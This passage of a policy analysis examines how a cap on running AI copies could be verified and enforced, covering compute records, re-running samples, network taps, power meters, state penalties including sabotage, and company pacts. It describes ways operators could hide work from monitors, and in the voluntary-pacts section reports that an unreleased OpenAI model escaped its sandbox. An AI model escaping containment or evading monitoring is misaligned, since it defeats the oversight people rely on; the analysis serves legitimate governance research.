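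The size of the model matters just as much. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. With a model 100 times larger, the same fleet would answer only about 170 million. If output falls in proportion to size, the number of copies that the fleet producing 100 million tokens a second could run would vary widely with the size of the model.

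| Model | Speed of each copy (tokens per second) | Total output (tokens per second) | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 100 million | 2 million |
| Original | 500 | 100 million | 200,000 |
| A tenth of the size | 50 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| Ten times the size | 50 | 10 million | 200,000 |

Under a cap on the number of copies, switching to faster ones could get much more work done. If a copy that runs ten times as fast does ten times the work, and λ is 0.5, then 200,000 fast copies do about 3.2 times as much as 2 million slow ones. The advantage shrinks if the copies spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

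A cap on computing power or tokens avoids some of this trouble, because 2 million slow copies and 200,000 fast ones use roughly the same allowance. It also sets a rough ceiling on the number of copies. If a copy must produce at least 20 tokens a second to be useful, a company allowed 100 million tokens a second can run at most 5 million useful copies.

Tokens are easy to count, and many companies already bill by them, but a token from a large model takes more computation and is usually worth more than one from a small model. Computing power is a measure more closely tied to the physical hardware. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable limits on the computation used to deploy AI, mainly to cut emissions and help smaller companies. But Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how companies count computing power create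 loopholes in laws that rely on those counts.

### What a company's own records would show

A company has to keep some record of what its chips do, if only to bill its customers. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to extend such records into a database that covers every job. Each entry would give the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the period and the person or account responsible. If the job ran a model, the entry would also give the model's name and the number of tokens, and it would include a transcript unless the company had promised the customer not to keep one. An entry for a research job would link to any agents the job started.

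The company would then sort the jobs into categories. In one illustration, research that improves AI capabilities takes 64% of the computing power and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% serves customers while also producing material for training. Systems that watch for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. Idle chips include spares, broken machines and new racks that are not yet in use.

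About every two weeks, the company would publish these shares, the rates it used to convert between types of chip, and its estimated error. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the whole disclosure, and the company would include any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. A report every two weeks is frequent enough if a decisive lead takes five and a half months to build, but not if it takes two weeks.

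Auditors could calculate the number of copies from the database, even though it isn't one of these categories. If a day's entries add up to 24 million hours of work by agents, an average of one million copies were running that day. But 24 million copies working for one hour would give the same total, so the auditors would have to use the start and end times to find the peak.

The most difficult judgement for auditors in this scheme is whether research improves capabilities, and Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot draw a clear line. A copying cap would avoid that judgement, because every copy counts whatever it is working on. But idle chips would matter more, because they could run extra copies. Suppose a company has a million chips and its permitted copies occupy 100,000 of them. If 7% of the million are idle, they are enough to run 70% more copies.

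Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their proposal would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to evade it. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any of its details. If the 6% is a share of a company's total computing power, its importance for a copying cap depends on how much of that power the permitted copies use.

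| Share of the company's computing power used by permitted copies | Extra copies that the error could conceal | Extra output at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 6% |
| 10% | 60% | 26% |
| 1% | 600% | 165% |

An error of 6% would be tolerable if members were running nearly as many copies as their hardware allowed. If the cap were far below what the hardware could run, the same error could hide a breakout, and members would have to limit chips as well.

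### Re-running a sample

To check a company's database for false entries, inspectors could pick entries at random, run the same model on the same input using machines they trust, and compare the results. As with missing chips, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching a company that falsifies 1% of its entries. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance takes 3,000 checks, according to Cankaya's system overview. These numbers don't depend on the size of the fleet, so the cost of checking relative to fleet size falls as fleets grow.

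Two AI chips can get slightly different answers to the same calculation because they round off numbers as they add them. The result depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the size of the batch, so a cheat could blame any mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the rounding is usually repeatable. Separate chips of the same model gave results that matched to the last digit when the software, number format and batch size were also the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip, although the full test used a small AI model with 4 billion weights.

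The effect of batch size on rounding could be very useful for checking a copying cap. If a company records batches of 32 requests but runs batches of 64, a re-run based on its records will often give slightly different numbers. This comes close to counting the copies on a group of chips directly. It doesn't always work, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results. Batch size also stopped making any difference when the models were processing long prompts. Identical results became rarer as the models generated more text, so long answers should provide the best evidence.

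Recording the batch size adds very little overhead, since it is only one number per run of the model. Another solution is to make the chips give the same result for a request whatever the batch size. An early version of this reduced output by about 20%, though the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little loss with its V4 models. This approach would make re-running simpler but would also remove the evidence of how many requests the chips were handling.

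In a published exchange about the system overview, one critic objected that exact re-running would slow everyone's work, not just cheats'. All the software, from the mathematical libraries to the programs that divide work among chips, would have to give repeatable results, and any update might break this. Companies would have a strong incentive to move serious work to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal when companies run models. The critic agreed but said that training is harder, partly because each step depends on the ones before it and inspectors can't easily check one in isolation.

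That concession covers most of what a copying cap needs, since copies are models being run. But a company's other chips may be training new models, and inspectors would have to confirm that those chips were not running extra copies instead. The critic also worried that inspectors could get used to false alarms, which would let a cheat hide among the errors. An exact mismatch in a calculation is at least less ambiguous than a judgement about what an AI system is being used for, which inspectors would also have to make under the system overview's proposal.

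A more basic limit of re-running is that it tests only the work the company has recorded. Inspectors will never select a copy missing from the database, so they need another way to discover it.

### Watching network traffic, power and memory

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting one on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The taps would turn the data into hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal what it contains. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later demand the data behind some of them. If the company withheld or changed the data, it would fail the check.

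The purpose is to stop the owner from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the building. Unrecorded copies that answer customers would produce a lot of traffic that the owner couldn't explain. Research agents are harder to notice because they may exchange millions of messages inside the data centre and send out only a short result. The system overview therefore suggests putting taps around groups of a few hundred chips to record the text passing between those groups too.

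According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the upfront cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world would be less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside is harder. The aim is to keep the cost of the whole system, including re-running, below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Stock exchanges already use network taps to record trading, but engineers have not yet built and tested a version that could withstand a hostile state.

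Power meters don't depend on the owner's chips or software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the supply cable of a single Nvidia chip and recorded its current for 23 hours. Kimpson then built a detector using only recordings of permitted activity, in which the chip ran a model or sat idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

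The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, 100,000 chips would give inspectors more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are making them, the detector may later miss training without showing any sign of a fault.

The main problem for a copying cap is that the detector identifies the type of work a chip is doing, not the number of copies it is serving. It would classify a chip serving 20 copies and a chip serving 40 the same way, as running a model. Sensors might still reveal that chips the owner had declared idle were in use.

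A power meter cannot accurately measure how much work a chip does. The energy that a calculation uses depends on the precision of the arithmetic and on the numbers involved, so the same reading can fit very different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, a meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of an Nvidia A100 chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use faster, less precise arithmetic. In an actual test, they hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

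If inspectors can also re-run the declared work, and several other restrictions hold, the uncertainty falls to about 6% of capacity. Dean and Larsen's figure is the same, but theirs is an estimate for a whole company's accounts, while this one is an upper limit calculated for individual chips. In both cases, most of the improvement would come from combining methods, because power readings alone are a weak check.

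Inspectors could also make sure that spare chips have no room for a model. The system overview describes filling their memory with random data and demanding randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. An owner who had replaced the data with a model couldn't answer in time. Filling the main memory of a group of machines takes tens of minutes. The machines can't do other work during that time, but this hardly matters for spare chips. Inspectors would have to repeat the test often, because an owner planning a breakout could clear the memory within minutes. The method is at an early stage, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* classes the related idea of repeatedly wiping the memory of working chips as "maybe impractical".

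### A data centre that both sides trust

To re-run a company's work, inspectors need its models and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) suggests doing this in a neutral data centre that rival states inspect and guard together. Simple devices in the company's own data centres would first produce hashes of its work. The company would later bring the data to the neutral site, where computers would check it against the hashes, run the agreed tests and release only the results. For a copying cap, the result could be just the number of copies running at a moment the inspectors had chosen.

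Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. In their summary, they assume five years of work. They deliberately considered a hard case, in which states would use AI for secret military purposes and developers could train large models across many small sites. Developing verification for an easier case might take less time.

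Companies could start with weaker technology that already exists. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points to confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that protects data while the chip processes it. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have used this kind of technology to run jointly inspected code on private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models. But it was not designed to resist the United States or China, so rival states could hardly rely on it to protect military secrets.

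The system overview goes further and assumes that rivals will never trust the same chip. Its design would put at least three sets of machines in a sealed room at the company's own site. The company would trust one set, the inspectors another and a third party the last. Each set would run the same check separately, and no result would leave the room unless all the sets produced the same result. The equipment might fit into three server racks, which would be far easier to guard than a whole data centre.

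Baker and colleagues compared the main technical methods in July 2025. Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view of what they were doing, but owners might have to replace insecure chips. Network taps and power sensors could be fitted to existing chips, although the strongest kinds of tap would require redesigned equipment around them. Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get round all these methods until researchers had made substantial progress. Their analysis covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, but a breakout might take only weeks and leave less evidence.

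*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy in December 2026. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a more hopeful view of re-running, which governments could probably put securely in place with a year's preparation. A copying cap that started now would have to rely mainly on chip counts and company records, and would be safest if members had few spare chips.

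### More copies from the same chips each year

Even if a fixed cap on computing power were measured perfectly, it would permit more copies each year, because models are becoming more efficient. If a copy of a given ability needs a tenth as much computing power as it did a year earlier, a company could run ten times as many such copies without breaking the cap. If efficiency triples each year, the same increase takes a little over two years.

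To keep the number of copies constant, members would have to cut the allowance every year, by two thirds if efficiency triples and by 90% if it improves tenfold. They would also need an agreed way to measure ability. Owners might respond to the efficiency gains by running larger models or using more computation for each task instead of running ten times as many copies, and a yearly cut would then restrict the most capable systems along with the older ones.

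A cap on the number of copies doesn't loosen as efficiency improves, but it makes hidden chips more dangerous. Suppose a cap allows a million copies and a defector has hidden chips that can run another 10,000. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the hidden chips could run a million equally capable copies after two years, as many as the cap allows. If it improves threefold a year, they could run 90,000. Under a cap on computing power, the permitted copies would multiply as fast as the hidden ones, so the defector's share would not grow.

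A company that discovers a more efficient way to run models may keep it secret. It could then run ten times as many copies with the same number of chips, power use and total computing. Inspectors would notice only if they also checked which models the company was running or how many tokens those models were producing.

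## What penalties could keep states within a cap

No authority above states can punish one that exceeds a cap on AI copies, so any penalty has to come from other states. To deter a breach, the penalty must outweigh what the violator would gain, and it must take effect before the violator's lead becomes irreversible. The states threatening the penalty must also be better off imposing it than letting the breach go, or the threat won't be credible.

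Some breaches escape notice, so the penalty has to be larger than the gain. Let T be what a state gets by exceeding the cap unanswered, C what it gets by keeping the cap, q the chance that others expose the breach in time, and P the cost of the penalty to the defector. Keeping the cap is at least as good if

qP ≥ T − C.

With Gan's payoffs, a state gains 0.7 by cheating (T − C). If the chance of detection (q) is 32%, the penalty must be at least 2.2, nearly as much as the whole agreement is worth to the state (2.5). If q is 90%, a penalty of 0.78 is enough. Better detection can therefore make up for weaker penalties.

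### Resuming the race

The simplest penalty is for the other members to drop the cap too. A state that cheated expecting 3.2 then gets 1.0. Members with spare chips could respond within hours, but the others would have to find hardware first. The main weakness is that restarting the race endangers the states that impose the penalty as well as the one that cheated.

Gan works out when restarting is a believable reply. A state that has discovered a breach can restart or go on waiting, and restarting is better if

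(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

Z is the value of strategic control, χ (chi) is the share of it the state would expect to win in a race, and Y is the value of survival apart from control. The chance of catastrophe is p₁ if only the defector advances and p₂ if both do. Advancing costs c and holding back costs d. The left side is the control the state would win back, discounted by the chance that a catastrophe wipes it out. The right side is the extra cost of racing plus the extra danger to everything else the state values.

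In the main example, Y is 1, Z is 4 and c − d is 0.6. Changing the other numbers can turn a believable threat into a bluff.

| Situation | p₁ | p₂ | χ | Left side | Right side | Would the state restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 20% | 40% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| A race is much more dangerous than one defector | 20% | 60% | 50% | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |
| One defector is as dangerous as a race | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
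| The state expects to do badly in a race | 20% | 40% | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |

Fear of disaster makes a threat to restart less credible mainly when a second racer would add a lot of danger. If a lone defector creates a 20% risk of disaster, restarting stops being worthwhile once a race would raise that risk above about 53%. But if the defector's copies are already as dangerous as a full race, joining in adds no risk. A state's threat can also lack credibility because the state is weak. With the main example's risks, a state that expects less than a third of the control in a race would not restart, so a stronger rival could ignore its threats.

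With the higher risks from Gan's own simulation, the threat to restart the race is a bluff for the first six months, and by month 10.4 the response window is too short for the agreement to hold. Cooperation is therefore possible for only about four months. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from avoiding a race that they will pay for enough monitoring for only a few days. The threat of resuming the race therefore works best as a penalty for governments that fear a race enough to want a cap, but not so much that they would never race.

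Unlike the countries Gan describes, members of a copying cap could respond in proportion, for example by running 20% more copies when a rival runs 20% more. This adds less danger than an unrestricted race, so a potential defector is more likely to believe the threat. But a defector would keep any lead it had built before the others found out.

### Cutting off chips and cloud access

A state that controls the supply of AI chips can ban their sale to a defector and order its own cloud companies to end the defector's rentals. Ending rentals can take effect at once, but a sales ban works much more slowly because it only stops the defector from adding hardware. Ordinary chips keep working without their maker's permission, so a company that already owns 900,000 spare chips could continue its breakout.

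Losing chips also slows a state's research less than proportionally. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds only about 1.5 months to the 12 it needs to catch up. If research speed scales with the square root of computing power, that slowdown would require taking away about 44% of the computing power the follower uses for research. The number of copies a state can run falls in proportion to the chips it loses, so losing 44% of them means 44% fewer copies of the same model.

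For years the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, though not to enforce a cap. Those companies could still rent the chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop such rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion.

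Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several if they are networked to work as one. AI copies doing separate jobs don't need to share a site, so a company could in principle spread them over many unconnected data centres that each stay below the threshold.

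It is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese laboratories. A week after it took effect, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with two of them. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The model was already late, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers.

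With Gan's exponent of 0.5, halving a laboratory's research speed would require taking away three quarters of its computing power. The time between releases is only a rough guide to research speed, but Moonshot's estimate suggests the company relies heavily on rented chips.

Chip shortages also give laboratories a reason to make their models more efficient. The Business Times reports that Z.AI's new GLM-5.4 has 750 billion weights but matches models with two to three trillion. If the number of copies rises in proportion as models shrink, the same chips could run about three to four times as many copies of GLM-5.4 as of the larger models. A laboratory that switched to the smaller model could then lose half its chips and still run more copies than before.

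Evasion is another problem. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using such chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

The threat of cutting off chips can deter only a state that still has access to them. If the United States refuses to sell China its best chips whether or not China keeps to the cap, China loses no chips by breaking it. To gain leverage, the United States would have to supply chips while China complied, but China could later use those chips to break out of the cap.

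### Trade measures

Governments can also restrict imports from a state that breaks the cap, bar its companies from their markets and refuse visas to its officials. They can announce these measures within days, but the losses build up over months or years, so a state that expects a decisive lead in six months has little reason to worry about its exports next year. The governments that impose the measures also lose trade.

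Trade measures fit smaller breaches better. If a slight overrun would raise a state's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6, and others have a 32% chance of exposing it, a penalty of about 0.31 is enough to deter it, compared with the 2.2 needed to deter a full breakout.

Trade penalties may also work well against countries that help a defector. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rule could face import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower standing in the American export-control system. The bureau could also blacklist the people and companies involved. A country that hosts data centres for a foreign laboratory earns money from them but does not gain a decisive lead, so a moderate loss of trade could outweigh the benefit.

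The same rule also shows that governments don't always carry out their plans. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new rule formally scraps the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips but was never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, amid protests from industry and American allies. A defector might reasonably expect similar protests to weaken any penalty that costs the other members a lot of business.

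### Sabotage and force

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. That prospect should deter states from trying.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible escalating attacks, from hacking and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. These could take effect quickly if the attacker had prepared them in advance. Precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. The United States also used cyber sabotage against North Korea, which built nuclear weapons anyway.

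A threat of sabotage may be believable when a threat to race is not, because sabotage can stop the defector without adding a second racer. In Gan's main example, a state that keeps waiting after a breach gets a payoff of 0.6, and a state under a working cap gets 2.5. Suppose sabotage would either restore the cap or start a war, and war would give the state a payoff of zero. The state would then do better to sabotage than to wait if the chance of war was below 76%. These assumptions are generous to sabotage, but they show how a frightened government could persuade itself to accept an enormous risk of war.

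*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that MAIM is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney thinks China could follow American AI projects closely, since it has capable spies and American security probably isn't good enough to keep them out. But Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shared those doubts might see a breakout and not recognise the danger.

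It is also hard to decide what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear. A missile launch is a distinct event, whereas AI can improve gradually. *Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who hasn't heard of the threat, or doesn't take it seriously, will not slow down.

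A copying cap would at least give states an agreed numerical threshold. But a government might have to rely on chip counts, power readings and disputed records to decide whether to attack a data centre.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war between nuclear powers. *Against racing to AGI* calls this a substantial drawback, but accepts that an open race also raises the risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce that risk by making clear beforehand how responses would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them. These measures also address some of the concerns about detection and thresholds.

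Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later response to the debate, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn that impulse into stable deterrence. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't show that threatening sabotage would prevent a breakout or a war.

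Copies are also difficult to sabotage because they can restart from saved weights on any suitable chips. Suppose a defector has spread a million chips evenly over ten sites and needs only 100,000 of them to run the copies it is permitted. Attackers would have to disable nine sites to force it back within the cap. Disabling five would halve the number of copies but slow research by only about 29%, if research speed rises with the square root of the number of copies (an exponent of 0.5).

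*Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence of this kind will be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. Even a few stable years could make it harder to build AI systems that are safe for everyone, because each state, while policing its rivals, would want systems that strongly favoured it so that it could stay competitive.

### Chips that refuse forbidden work

Compliance would depend less on punishment if AI chips blocked forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie propose locks that no state could change without its partners' approval. The locks' rules would expire after, say, three months, so owners couldn't keep using old ones. If members couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the current ones.

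Chips could probably enforce a limit on quantity more easily than a ban on harmful uses, since harm often depends on what people do with the results. But one chip can't detect how many copies other chips are running. Members could solve this by issuing operating licences for a fixed number of chips. Aarne and Petrie note that licences could also help when a government claims to have lost some chips. The other members could refuse to license those chips, which wouldn't hurt the government if it had really lost them.

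Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc a veto over large new deployments of existing models. This is close to a copying cap, though they expect it to be difficult to build. A simpler system would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI hardware. They compare this to a less violent version of MAIM, in which a state could stop a rival's project without bombing it. The system would also give lagging states some bargaining power with the leaders.

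The complete system was still a proposal in April 2025, but engineers had built some possible parts. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for security hardware, and seL4 is the core of a highly secure operating system. Manufacturers also sell security modules and tamper-resistant equipment, but Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial products are rarely secure enough to resist a hostile state. Governments might also suspect one another of hiding back doors in the design. To address this, each device could have two security processors, one from each bloc, and work only when both agree. Members would still have to register and monitor older chips without the lock.

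If the lock failed for one state only, that state could prolong its advantage by refusing to sign the update that would unlock its rivals' chips. The rivals would then have to break their own locks, make unlocked chips or use force. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this situation could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states. An emergency procedure could let the other members unlock their chips without the defector's signature, but a false accusation could start a race.

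### Enforcement in the 2025 draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit AI training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits. It would control exports of AI chips and of the materials and equipment for making them, and could add economic sanctions and visa bans. If a state still tried to develop superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project, by force if necessary. States that joined could receive benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

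These penalties could put a lot of pressure on smaller states if both the United States and China backed them. It is much less clear who would punish either of those two. They would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and each would check the other's compliance itself. If one broke the rules, the other would have to rely on the same threats of racing, denial, sanctions or sabotage, which would have the same weaknesses.

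To work as a copying cap, the draft would also need a ceiling on how much AI each state could run. It limits training but allows the use of existing AI, so a state could run a hundred times as many copies of an existing model without exceeding the limits. Under the draft, inspectors would begin by checking whether chips were training new models or running old ones. To enforce a copying cap, they would also have to measure how much work the chips were doing.

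Penalties would have to reflect the size of the breach, since the number of copies can slightly exceed the cap by accident. Members might answer a 5% overrun with a temporary halt to chip sales and reserve the threat of racing or sabotage for a tenfold increase. They would also need to agree on the first response in advance, because a state could start extra copies long before a council finished debating sanctions. The draft already provides for gathering chips into monitored sites, so it could also let inspectors disconnect spare chips there while members investigate.

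The draft's restrictions on AI research would be worth keeping under a copying cap. Scher and colleagues include them because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous. Slower progress in algorithms would also limit how many copies a defector could run on hidden chips, giving the other members more time to find the chips.

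## How a cap could bind competing companies

Companies should be easier than states to hold to a cap on AI copies, because they answer to a government. But companies compete for customers, can move work abroad, and may break competition law if they agree with each other to limit copying. A company could set its own cap, join a voluntary pact with its rivals, or obey a law that binds them all.

### The cost of going first

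Suppose companies A and B each sell the work of 100,000 copies. Customers pay $50,000 a year for each copy, and each copy costs $40,000 a year to run, so each company makes an annual profit of $1 billion. A then limits itself to 60,000 copies. B has spare chips and takes on every customer that A turns away.

| | A's copies | B's copies | Price per copy | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
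| No cap | 100,000 | 100,000 | $50,000 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Only A is capped | 60,000 | 140,000 | $50,000 | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Both are capped | 60,000 | 60,000 | $60,000 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Both are capped, but B cheats | 60,000 | 100,000 | $55,000 | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |

If A caps only itself, it loses $400 million a year, and the world still has 200,000 copies running. If the cap covers both companies, A's customers can't switch to another supplier, and scarcity pushes up the price. Any price above about $56,700 leaves both companies better off than they were without a cap. However, B can then gain another $300 million by secretly going back to 100,000 copies, so the companies face a prisoner's dilemma unless someone inspects them and punishes cheating.

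Real customers don't all switch at once, and some would wait for a model they preferred. But a company that capped itself alone would have to turn new customers away for as long as the cap lasted. OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because it lacked computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

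In the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down alone in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies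 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay probably did much less to slow dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research.

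Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. A copying cap that covered only a company's newest model would have the same weakness.

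Investors did not seem alarmed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a short training delay doesn't force a company to turn customers away.

Amodei (2026) thinks one company's restraint can spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits do this, Amodei says, other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in the lead.

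The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company racing to stay ahead also encourages its rivals to race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he adds that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate". Recruitment may persuade companies to adopt cheap safety practices, but it seems unlikely to persuade them to give up 40% of their sales.

### Voluntary pacts

OpenAI has also held back at times. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI later said that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". By then, chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

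The heads of rival companies quickly supported slowing down in principle. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, Amodei called for a slower pace one Saturday morning in September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

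Later that month, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala).

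A copying cap this weak would let B collect its extra $300 million at the risk of some embarrassment. Outside inspectors would make cheating harder. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Under a copying cap, evaluators could check a company's computing records, but someone else would still have to punish any violations they found.

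### A shared limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that all the leading companies could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests comparing models by their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Suppose a model reads n tokens and gives probability pᵢ to the i-th one before seeing it. Its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to reach a specific milestone. He published OpenAI's figures, although this shows competitors where the company stands.

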